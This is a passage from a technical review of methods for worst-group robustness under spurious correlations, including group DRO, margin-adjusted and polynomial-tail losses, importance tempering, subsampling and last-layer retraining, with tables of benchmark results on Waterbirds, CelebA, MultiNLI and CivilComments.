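The comparison with group DRO is uneven because the two methods learned from different data. Rudner and colleagues fine-tuned on 85% of the validation set and, for simplicity, computed both terms of the objective on it. On Waterbirds, that portion contains about 113 waterbirds on land, twice as many as the training set has, and its backgrounds are balanced. The better data could account for much of the gain.

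One experiment isolated the parameter shift by setting $\rho=0$ in a version that retrains only the final layer. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.2% to 83.2% on CelebA, but by only 0.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on MultiNLI. The shift lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 2.4 points.

The method has three settings beyond those of penalised ERM: $\lambda$, $\rho$ and the strength of the reweighting. The chosen $\lambda$ for the full network ranged from 10 on MultiNLI to 200 on CelebA. Only 15% of the validation set was left for tuning. On Waterbirds, that 15% includes about 20 waterbirds on land, so one image changes the group's accuracy by about 5 points. Fine-tuning on the much smaller validation sets lasted 40 epochs for Waterbirds, 10 for CelebA and 1 for MultiNLI. The paper does not report how accuracy changes over a longer run.

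Weight averaging also leads to flat solutions, by averaging the parameters from several points in a training run. It avoids the second pass that sharpness-aware training needs. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) reported no known earlier work connecting flatness with changes in group proportions. Tests of weight averaging with group labels still seem to be scarce, so its effect on the late decline is unknown. The effect would probably depend largely on when the averaging starts, since an average of checkpoints that have all memorised the rare examples may be no better than the individual checkpoints.

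### Penalties on the learned features

A penalty can also act on the embedding, the vector of features that a network passes to its final layer. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* adds such a penalty, called SCER, to group DRO. It computes the mean embedding of every group and then two directions:

- The spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the average difference between groups with the same label but different attributes, such as waterbirds on water and on land.
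- The core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ is the average difference between groups with the same attribute but different labels.

For a final-layer weight vector $\beta$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings, the influence of a direction $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta}}.$$

The influence of a direction $\Delta$ is how far a move along it shifts the classifier's score, measured in standard deviations of that score. SCER penalises the influence of the spurious direction and rewards that of the core direction.

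The paper derives this from a simplified model with two classes, normally distributed embeddings and almost no minority examples. If $a$ is the spurious influence and $b$ the core influence, the worst-group error of an ERM classifier that relies on the spurious feature is $\Phi\big(\tfrac12a-\tfrac12b\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $a=1$ and $b=3$, the error is 16%, and halving $a$ reduces it to 11%. The method takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences, but the derivation does not, so the formula motivates the penalty but does not describe it exactly. The method also computes the group means from training examples, so for a memorised group they may be poor predictors of where new examples will fall.

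The next table compares worst-group test accuracy, in percent, for group DRO without and with SCER. The two comparisons use different baselines, both taken from earlier papers. For CivilComments, the first comparison uses 16 groups and the second uses four.

| Dataset | First comparison | Early-stopped group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 78.6 → 91.2 | 90.7 → 91.7 |
| CelebA | 89.0 → 91.4 | 90.6 → 91.9 |
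| MultiNLI | 76.0 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 → 74.0 | 80.4 → 82.9 |

The 12.6-point gain on Waterbirds shrinks to 1.0 point against the stronger baseline. The 4.4-point gain on MultiNLI also depends on the baseline, because Sagawa and colleagues already reached 77.7% with group DRO after three epochs. In the first comparison, average accuracy rose by 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA, and fell by 0.7 on MultiNLI and 0.1 on CivilComments.

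SCER adds two coefficients to tune and makes each training step take about 8% longer. On CelebA, using either coefficient alone produced most of the gain. With the default batch size, the runs lasted roughly 110 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA, long enough for worst-group accuracy to decline. But the published accuracies come from the checkpoints where worst-group accuracy was highest, so they do not show whether SCER prevents a later decline.

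*Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) penalises the size of the embeddings without using group means. Its method, ElRep, arranges the embeddings in a matrix and adds two penalties to ERM or group DRO. The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, favours embeddings that vary in only a few directions. The squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries, keeps the nuclear norm from discarding useful features that are closely related to each other.

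In a linear test on artificial data, the squared error in an environment absent from training was 63.9 without a penalty, 12.8 with a simple counterpart of the nuclear norm, 13.6 with an ℓ2 penalty and 11.8 with both. Having some penalty mattered far more than which one, since the three penalized errors differ by less than 2 and have standard errors of about 4.

Results with group DRO vary more by dataset. The SCER paper lists ElRep at 88.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, with average accuracy near 93% on both. In the SCER paper's own run on MultiNLI, ElRep reached only 66.8% worst-group accuracy and 69.0% average accuracy, about 9 and 12 points below group DRO alone.

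## Can a different loss function keep the group weights effective?

A different loss can make the group settings matter even after a model has fitted every training example, but in experiments it has not replaced early stopping. Zhai and colleagues conclude from their theory that progress needs either methods other than reweighting or losses designed for reweighting. Researchers have tried two kinds of loss: those that require a larger margin $m$ for small groups, and those that shrink more slowly as the margin grows.

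### Margins instead of weights

A weight on the logistic loss only shifts the margin, so its effect fades, but multiplying the margin itself by a constant $\Delta$ has a lasting effect. For large $m$,

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta m}\big)\approx e^{-\Delta m}.$$

Late in training, the examples that determine the boundary have roughly equal values of $\Delta m$. If one group has $\Delta=\tfrac13$ and the other has $\Delta=1$, the first group's margin is therefore three times as large. A linear classifier then approaches the direction of the solution to

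$$\min_\theta\ \|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i\ge \frac{1}{\Delta_{g_i}}\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Suppose a common group sits at $x=-1$ with label −1, a rare group sits at $x=1$ with label 1, and the classifier uses the sign of $wx+b$. The margins are $w-b$ for the common group and $w+b$ for the rare one. If both must be at least 1, the solution is $w=1$, $b=0$, which puts the boundary at 0. A weight of 27 on the rare group pushes the boundary towards the common group early in training, but the boundary then drifts back to 0. If the rare group must instead reach a margin of 3, the solution is $w=2$, $b=1$. The boundary is then at −0.5, three times as far from the rare group as from the common one, and further training does not move it back to 0.

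A larger margin can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In the earlier linear model, with 950 majority examples, 50 minority examples and noise vectors of squared length 400, suppose the majority must reach a margin of 1. The next table shows the limiting ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight.

| Margin required of the minority | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.61 |
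| 2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.02 |
| 8 | −0.32 |
| 19 | −0.64 |

The first row shows where ERM and fixed reweighting both end up. With a margin of 2, the model correctly classifies the bird with the half-hidden bill (core feature 0.5) without early stopping. Above a margin of about 4.1, the ratio is negative, so the model uses the background in reverse and has less room for variation in the majority. A margin of 19, the ratio of the group sizes, would be far too large here.

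### The vector-scaling loss

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine two earlier corrections for unequal classes and extend them to groups. Their vector-scaling loss is

$$\ell=\omega_g\,\log\big(1+e^{\iota_g-\Delta_g m}\big).$$

$\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ is an additive adjustment and $\Delta_g$ is a multiplicative one. If every $\Delta_g$ is 1, the loss is logit adjustment, named after the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

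For large margins, the loss is close to $\omega_g e^{\iota_g}e^{-\Delta_g m}$. The additive adjustment $\iota_g$ therefore acts as another weight, $e^{\iota_g}$, and its effect fades like that of $\omega_g$. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, only the multiplicative adjustment $\Delta_g$ affects the direction the classifier converges to.

The multiplicative adjustment puts the rare group at a disadvantage at the start of training. The group needs a small $\Delta_g$ to get a large margin, but when all scores are zero, the gradient for an example is proportional to $\Delta_g$, so a small value acts like a small weight. An additive adjustment can offset this by raising the rare group's early gradients.

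For Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set $\Delta_g$ to the group's size divided by the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. This gives 0.29 for waterbirds on land, so their required margin is about 3.5 times that of landbirds on land, the largest group. The paper's formula for the additive adjustment gives rare groups a lower value, which would slow their early learning further. The sign in the formula may therefore be a misprint.

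They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 300 epochs without early stopping and reported results from the last epoch. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 68.1 (2.2) | 75.2 (2.1) |
| Additive adjustment | 70.1 (2.6) | 74.3 (2.5) |
| Multiplicative adjustment | 75.4 (2.2) | 79.9 (1.5) |
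| Vector-scaling | 76.7 (2.3) | 78.9 (1.0) |

These results match the theory well. The additive adjustment alone made little difference, while the multiplicative one added 7.3 points without group DRO and 4.7 with it. Fixed adjustments without group DRO did about as well as group DRO with the ordinary loss.

Even so, the best result, 79.9%, is below the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from group DRO after one epoch and the 84.6% they got with a strong ℓ2 penalty. Kini and colleagues did not tune the power of 0.3, so better settings may exist.

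### Adjusting the scores after training

An additive adjustment applied after training does keep its effect, because no further training can undo it. Mor and Carmon (2025) analyse this version for classes of unequal size in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, and find that a well-chosen shift in each class's score largely corrects the imbalance.

Shifting the scores is less useful for groups, because the attribute is usually unknown at test time and the shift can only depend on the class. Raising the score for "waterbird" would help waterbirds on land but hurt landbirds on water, and the model would still rely on the background as much as before.

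*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes a way around this. It first infers each training example's group from the mistakes of a deliberately biased model. It then trains a linear layer to predict groups instead of classes, with an additive adjustment for group frequency, and combines the weights of each class's groups into one classifier. The adjustment is still part of the training loss, so in theory its effect would fade if the linear layer could separate the groups perfectly and training ran long enough.

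### A loss with a slower tail

The other approach keeps ordinary weights and changes the shape of the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the logistic loss for the fading of the weights. They replace it with a polynomial one:

$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(m) & \text{if } m<\beta\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{(m-\beta+1)^{\alpha}} & \text{if } m\ge\beta\end{cases}$$

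In the experiments $\beta=1$, and $\ell_{\text{left}}$ is a rescaled logistic loss. For large margins the weighted loss is close to

$$\frac{q}{m^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{\big(m/q^{1/\alpha}\big)^{\alpha}}.$$

The weight now rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its effect does not shrink as the margins grow. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separable data approaches the direction that minimises $\sum_i q_i/m_i^{\alpha}$, which depends on the weights $q_i$.

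In the example on the line, with $\alpha=1$, the limit satisfies $q_{\text{rare}}/m_{\text{rare}}^3=q_{\text{common}}/m_{\text{common}}^3$. Weighting the rare group 27 times as heavily as the common group therefore makes its margin three times as large and puts the boundary at −0.5, where an explicit margin of 3 also puts it.

The cube also appears in their main theorem, which concerns two classes of unequal size in a very high-dimensional space. If the common class is $\tau$ times as large as the rare one, the weight on the rare class should be about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$. The test error then approaches zero as the data grow, provided the classes are far enough apart, whereas the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least one eighth of a balanced test set when the imbalance is severe.

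The experiment on groups used 2% of the CelebA training set, which left 33 images in the smallest group. A pretrained ResNet-50 was fine-tuned without regularisation past 100% training accuracy, ten times per setting. With squared weights, accuracy averaged over the four groups was 82.7% for the polynomial loss and 78.7% for the ordinary loss. Keeping the best checkpoint on validation data raised these figures to 85.9% and 85.1%. Training to the end therefore lowered accuracy by 3.2 points with the polynomial loss and 6.4 with the ordinary loss, but the ordinary loss with early stopping still did better than the polynomial loss without it.

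A second comparison, again without early stopping, used more thorough tuning for each method. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard errors in brackets. The methods in the middle column use fixed weights or adjustments.

| Loss | Fixed weights or adjustments | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 43.1 (2.9) | 60.4 (2.4) |
| Vector-scaling | 51.3 (1.5) | 58.2 (2.0) |
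| Polynomially-tailed | 53.3 (1.5) | 66.5 (1.9) |

The paper gives the same 43.1 (2.9) for the ordinary loss without weights. Fixed weights may have had no effect, but such an exact match could also be a copying error.

Group DRO with the ordinary loss beat both new losses with fixed settings. This is surprising if group DRO's weights stop mattering once the model fits the data, and it suggests that these networks were still far from the theoretical limit. Adding the polynomial loss to group DRO gained another 6.1 points, possibly because the training losses shrink more slowly, leaving more time for the group weights to change. In a linear model with $\alpha=2$, the value used here, the loss falls roughly as $1/\sqrt t$ instead of $1/t$.

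Discarding images until all groups were the same size gave the highest worst-group accuracy, 72.1%, but with a standard error of 8.6 points. The vector-scaling loss improved group DRO on Waterbirds but not here, although Wang and colleagues did not tune the loss and group DRO together.

### Importance tempering

*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) scales each example's margin by a factor for its group, much like the multiplicative part of the vector-scaling loss. It extends the margin result from linear classifiers to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once such a network fits its data, training moves towards a solution that satisfies the optimality conditions for the smallest norm under the scaled margins, though that solution may not have the smallest norm overall. The result excludes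 networks with ordinary bias terms, such as BERT.

Their explanation is that memorising each minority example takes a larger norm when the minority must reach a larger margin. In the earlier norm calculation, the classifier that ignored the core feature had less than half the squared norm of the one that ignored the spurious feature. If the minority must reach a margin of 3, the smallest squared norms are about 761 for ignoring the core feature and 719 for ignoring the spurious one, so the classifier that uses the core feature now has the smaller norm. Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also show that tempering can bring the error below one half in every group on the artificial data where Sagawa and colleagues proved that the reweighted max-margin classifier fails.

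For unequal classes, they derive an error bound that is lowest when the margins are proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, the same form as Sagawa and colleagues' group-size correction. Experiments on two image datasets were consistent with this rule. For spurious features, they recommend tuning the margin, because the best value also depends on how informative each feature is and how easy it is to learn. In the linear example, the best minority margin changes with the length of the noise vectors even though the group sizes stay the same. It is 4.1 when the squared length is 400, close to the 4.4 from the square-root rule, but 1.04 when the squared length is 4 and 18.2 when it is 40,000.

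The next table gives their worst-group accuracies in percent, without strong ℓ2 regularisation. The larger models are WideResNet-50 for images and BERT Large for text.

| Dataset and model | ERM | Fixed reweighting | Group DRO | Importance tempering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 60.0 | – | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 41.1 | 82.1 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 65.7 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
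| CelebA, larger model | 76.7 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 90.6 |
| MultiNLI, larger model | 74.0 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 78.9 |

In the first three rows, the ERM figures match the ends of Sagawa and colleagues' long runs, while the group DRO figures match their short runs, so the gains over ERM come partly from stopping early. Compared with group DRO, tempering was slightly better on the image datasets, slightly worse on MultiNLI, and better with both larger models. The table includes no training accuracies, so it does not show whether the tempered networks had fitted their data.

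Lu and colleagues also varied the width of a ten-layer network on CelebA, as Sagawa and colleagues had done. Fixed reweighting did best at width 20, with 85.0% worst-group accuracy, and tempering did best at width 100, with 86.7%. They argue that this refutes the idea that overparameterisation makes networks rely on spurious features. But they chose the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used fully trained models, so the two experiments measure different things. They also found that the best epoch came later with tempering than with ERM or reweighting, which suggests that tempering delays the decline in worst-group accuracy but does not show that tempering prevents it.

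### Weights for a model that cannot fit everything

*Thumb on the Scale* derives the best ordinary weights for a model too small to separate its training data, as often happens when researchers train only a final linear layer. The analysis assumes two normally distributed classes and squared loss. Let $n_c$ and $n_r$ be the numbers of common and rare examples, and $d$ the number of features. The weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates can be written as

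$$\rho=\frac{n_c-d/2}{n_r-d/2}.$$

With many examples per feature, the best weight is close to the usual ratio $n_c/n_r$. With 80 common examples, 20 rare ones and 20 features, the usual weight is 4 but the best weight is 7. With 38 features the best weight rises to 61, and with 40 or more no finite weight equalises the errors. The formula therefore covers both the case where ordinary weights work and the overparameterised case, where even extreme weights are not enough.

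The paper tests this on a fine-tuned ResNet-34 by retraining its final layer on small samples of validation images. For classifying straight hair in CelebA, three directions captured 99% of the variation in the features, so the tests used $d=3$. With 20 images, of which about 21% show straight hair, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and accuracy on the worse class was much higher with the formula's weight. With 1,000 images, the two weights are nearly equal, but a different weight worked better. The result also depends on how one counts the useful features, and both the theory and the tests concern classes instead of groups with spurious features.

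### Linear theory and real networks

Additive adjustments often work better in networks than the linear theory predicts. On CIFAR-10 with class sizes differing by up to 100 to 1, Kini and colleagues got 80.8% balanced accuracy from the additive adjustment and 79.6% from the multiplicative one. With half the classes large and half small, the figures were 78.2% and 73.3%. Part of the reason is that the multiplicative loss trains slowly. In a related run, it had reached only about 93% training accuracy after 200 epochs, compared with 97% when they included an additive term. After 300 epochs the two versions had nearly the same test accuracy, as the theory predicts.

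Wang and colleagues found a similar result that slow training does not explain, because they trained until the networks fitted the data. With ten cats for every dog in the training data, test accuracy was 66.9% with an additive adjustment, 60.2% with a multiplicative one and 60.5% with the ordinary loss. The additive adjustment was as strong as a 1,000-fold weight, so its effect may have had too little time to fade. The vector-scaling loss reached 69.3% only after a wider search over its settings, and 58.6% with settings from the originally recommended range.

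Mor and Carmon offer a possible reason why the multiplicative loss performed so poorly. One version of the loss multiplies each class's score by that class's factor, and another multiplies all of an example's scores by the factor for its true class. With two classes and a separate score for each, the first version has no effect on the limiting classifier. With three or more classes, it may fail to fit separable data, and in some cases it performs arbitrarily badly whatever its settings. The second version avoids these problems, and only it extends to groups, because a group's factor applies to a whole example, not to a single output.

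Their experiments only partly confirm this ranking. With a kernel classifier, which behaves like a linear model, the first version failed in some cases, as predicted. When they fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image model, the first version did about as well as the second but was more sensitive to its settings. No method was best in every experiment. In their theory, shifting the scores after training works better when the classes are equally easy to recognise or the larger classes are easier, and changing the margins may work better otherwise. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) also finds that the benefit of unequal margins depends on the data. Under severe imbalance, they matter most when the classes are moderately easy to tell apart.

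These newer analyses test imbalanced classes, so they do not replicate the results on Waterbirds and CelebA. The theoretical papers are also not fully independent, because Thrampoulidis co-wrote three of them: the vector-scaling paper, *Thumb on the Scale*, and, with Zhao, the 2026 study of early reweighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that early reweighting can further improve these modified losses, so the two approaches may work best together.

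## Do rebalanced data or retraining the last layer avoid the decline?

Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer have both largely avoided the decline in the experiments so far. Subsampling discards examples until all groups are the same size. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, it lost only 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, compared with 10.3 for group DRO. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features and refits only its final linear layer, on examples the network has not memorised. But subsampling removes most of the training data, and last-layer retraining works best with held-out examples that have group labels.

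### Why discarding examples has a lasting effect

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting does not change the max-margin classifier as long as every weight is positive, but removing examples near the decision boundary can change it.

In their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues explain that having fewer majority examples to memorise should help the worst group because it makes the model more likely to learn the solution that uses the core features.

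The earlier linear model, with 950 majority examples, 50 minority examples and noise vectors of squared length 400, shows how much data must be removed. The next table gives its limiting ratio of spurious weight to core weight.

| Majority examples kept | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
| --- | --- |
| 950 | 0.61 |
| 475 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0 |

Halving the number of majority examples barely helps. With fewer than 300 majority examples, the ratio falls below 0.5, and the fully trained model correctly classifies the bird with the half-hidden bill (core feature 0.5). When the groups are the same size, the model does not use the background.

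### How well subsampling works

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a subsample of 3.4% of the images. It misclassified 15.1% of the worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the images with fixed reweighting. The average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Larger networks had lower worst-group error than smaller ones after subsampling, but higher error under reweighting.

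Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling with fixed reweighting and group DRO on all four standard datasets. The next table shows worst-group test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Examples left after subsampling | Subsampling | Fixed reweighting | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 224 (4.7%) | 89.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 5,548 (3.4%) | 85.6 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
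| MultiNLI | 9,126 (4.4%) | 68.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 50,924 (18.9%) | 71.8 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Average | | 78.8 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| Average without early stopping or strong weight decay | | 77.3 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

With full tuning, group DRO has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, subsampling leads group DRO by 7.1 points. Subsampling still benefits from group labels in the validation data. Choosing the model by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require those labels, lowered subsampling's worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points.

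The training curves also show worst-group accuracy holding steady with subsampling on all four datasets, most clearly on Waterbirds. However, an epoch on a subsample covers fewer images. Sixty epochs on the CelebA subsample process about as many images as two epochs on the full dataset, and 360 epochs on the Waterbirds subsample process about as many as 17 full epochs. Part of the stability may therefore come from fewer training steps.

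The group-balancing curves from Hill and colleagues provide further evidence, since they show no collapse for subsampling on any of the four datasets.

### What subsampling costs

In Hill and colleagues' curves, subsampling had consistently lower average accuracy than the other methods, which they attribute to the lack of data.

On MultiNLI, subsampling was also 9.1 points behind group DRO on the worst group. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too rare in this dataset for balancing to be worthwhile. Only 7% of the pairs contain one, but subsampling discards 96% of the pairs to break the link between negation and contradiction.

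They also apply this explanation to fixed reweighting, which did about as badly on MultiNLI. They think a short reweighted run resembles subsampling, but their best reweighted run lasted two epochs, long enough to cover about two thirds of the examples in the large groups.

Subsampling by class instead of group can also shrink a small group that lies inside a large class. LaBonte and colleagues found that class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The training set has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so balancing the classes cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CelebA, the blond men belong to the smaller class, so class subsampling keeps them all and raises their share of the data.

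Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling altogether. It averaged 69.6% in their comparison, below the 73.5% for ERM, and reached only 51.2% on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues consider that advice too general because class subsampling was their best class-balancing method on CelebA.

### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards only part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. CivilComments has 238,523 non-toxic and 30,515 toxic comments. A 3:1 mixture keeps 91,545 randomly chosen non-toxic comments, and training then samples both classes equally often. Each toxic comment then comes up three times as often as each remaining non-toxic one, compared with 7.8 times if no comments were discarded.

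Without early stopping, mixture balancing had the highest worst-group accuracy of the class-balancing methods on CivilComments (77.6% with a 3:1 mixture) and Waterbirds (81.1% with 2:1). On CelebA, full class subsampling did better than mixture balancing, reaching 74.1%. The pattern was similar with two other families of image networks.

LaBonte and colleagues think mixtures work because they show the model more of the larger class without over-sampling the smaller one. But upsampling, subsampling and mixtures all take half their draws from the smaller class, so for a given number of draws, each toxic comment comes up equally often under all three. In runs of equal length, any advantage mixtures have over upsampling must therefore come from discarding majority examples, as one would expect if the memorisation argument is right.

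Another of their experiments supports this. They kept the full dataset and drew the larger class more often than the smaller one, for example twice as often. This worked less well than mixture balancing.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining relies on the network having learned the core features, even if its predictions depend on the spurious ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this with a pretrained ResNet-50 in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). After ERM training on their version of Waterbirds, the network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. When every training bird was on its usual background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the misleading backgrounds had barely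 affected how well the other networks could recognise birds.

Pretraining may have supplied many of those features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on composite images. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder image, the core feature, which determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear classifier could recover the core feature from the network's final features almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the digit always agreed with the label, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier could still recover the core feature if the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not reliably if it showed cars and trucks.

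Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute the features of each example in a held-out set.
3. Keep the same number of held-out examples from each group.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to their features by logistic regression.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the new last layer as setting each feature's importance for each class. Because the classifier is linear, Kirichenko and colleagues can also average the weights learned on ten balanced subsets, which uses more of the held-out data. Averaging the parameters of separately trained deep networks would not generally work.

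In the reported experiments, deep feature reweighting matched or outperformed the best earlier methods with much less computation. Retraining the last layer on held-out data gave significantly better results than reusing the original training data.

### Group DRO on the last layer

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, apply group DRO to the last layer. They train a network with ERM on part of the training set, typically 70%, and keep the epoch with the best average validation accuracy. They then freeze the features and train the last layer with group DRO on the remaining 30%, which must have group labels. They select the final model by worst-group validation accuracy.

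The next table shows why the separate split matters. It gives accuracies in percent on the two parts of the Waterbirds training set.

| Group | ERM on the images used to train it | ERM on the held-out images | Retrained model on the held-out images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 100 | 99.6 | 88.2 |
| Landbirds on water | 100 | 76.7 | 100 |
| Waterbirds on land | 100 | 44.4 | 100 |
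| Waterbirds on water | 100 | 90.8 | 92.3 |

The ERM model had fitted every image in the part of the data it was trained on, so its losses there were close to zero and provided little signal for retraining the last layer. It misclassified 10 of the 18 held-out waterbirds on land. These errors resemble those the model would make on new images, and group DRO could use them to adjust the layer. The last column measures how well the new layer fits its own training images, not its accuracy on new ones.

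The next table gives worst-group test accuracies, in percent, for several versions of the method. The first three group DRO figures in the top row come from the short runs in the 2019 paper.

| Training with group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network, full training set | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| Last layer, separate 30% | 89.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 |
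| Last layer, same data as ERM | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Whole network, separate 30% | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 69.1 |
| Last layer, half of the validation set | 90.9 | 88.5 | 77.4 | 70.3 |

On the image datasets, removing either the separate data or the frozen features lowered the method's worst-group accuracy by about 10 points or more. On CivilComments, removing either one didn't make much difference.

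Group DRO also worked better than the alternatives for training the last layer. On MultiNLI, it reached 78.0%, compared with 67.0% for reweighting and 64.0% for subsampling. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 81.1%, probably because the held-out data has only 18 images of waterbirds on land, so balancing the groups leaves 72 images in total.

### How far does this prevent overfitting?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the last layer is too simple to overfit as easily as a whole network. They support this with a bound on the worst-group generalisation gap of a linear classifier. Let $B$ be the largest allowed length of its weight vector and $X_g$ the matrix of features for group $g$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

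$$\max_g\big(L_g-\hat L_g\big)\le\max_g\left\{\frac{2B}{n_g}\|X_g\|_F+3(\log 2+B)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2n_g}}\right\}.$$

If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, the same form as the group-size correction for group DRO. The separate split matters here too, because the bound assumes the features were fixed before the retraining examples were drawn. But with 18 examples in the smallest of four groups, $B=1$ and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.4, well above the loss of 0.69 from guessing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are probably too loose to be informative.

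A linear layer can also memorise its training data. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, more than the 1,439 held-out Waterbirds images, so the layer can generally fit all of them. With unlimited training, the group weights would then stop mattering, as they do in a large network. Training seems to stop well short of that limit in practice, since Hill and colleagues found that a retrained last layer had still not reached the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. On CelebA, the separate split has 48,831 images, far more than the number of features, so the layer is much less likely to fit them all.

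The test most relevant to the late decline varied the length of the ERM stage on Waterbirds. After retraining the last layer, worst-group test accuracy was 88.0% with features from epoch 10, 89.7% from epoch 50 and 87.7% from epoch 250. The 2-point fall after epoch 50 is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from one run. Group DRO on the whole network became unstable on validation data after about 100 epochs, although its training accuracy stayed near 100%.

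Retraining also depended less on the ℓ2 penalty than whole-network group DRO did. As Nguyen and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA, group DRO improved from 81.7% to 87.8%, while the retrained model stayed between 90.0% and 91.5%. With a coefficient of 1, group DRO failed to train properly. On Waterbirds, neither method was very sensitive to the penalty.

The learning rate mattered more. At 0.1, the retrained model's worst-group accuracy fell to 82.8% on CelebA and 78.5% on Waterbirds, compared with about 90% at the best rates. Some CelebA settings had a standard deviation of almost 4 points across three runs.

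Retraining the last layer can work with few group labels. With 5% of the validation labels, including seven waterbirds on land, it reached 87.8% on Waterbirds, though this took extra tuning and a much stronger penalty. But it cannot restore features that the network has lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrain on selected features from all layers and report significant gains on several benchmarks.

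### Why last-layer retraining works

Hill and colleagues concluded in a December 2025 study that group balance in the held-out data explains most of the benefit of retraining the last layer. They set out to explain a puzzling result in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), which found that retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out groups were as unequal as those in the training set.

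Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. The majority group would dominate that average and bias the last layer. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so retraining on them might produce a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more equally.

To test this, they measured

$$\frac1K\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\big),$$

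where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the class averages, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero if the features collapse. It did not do so on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

The slow approach to the max-margin classifier was one problem for the hypothesis. Another was that a group's smallest margin in the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

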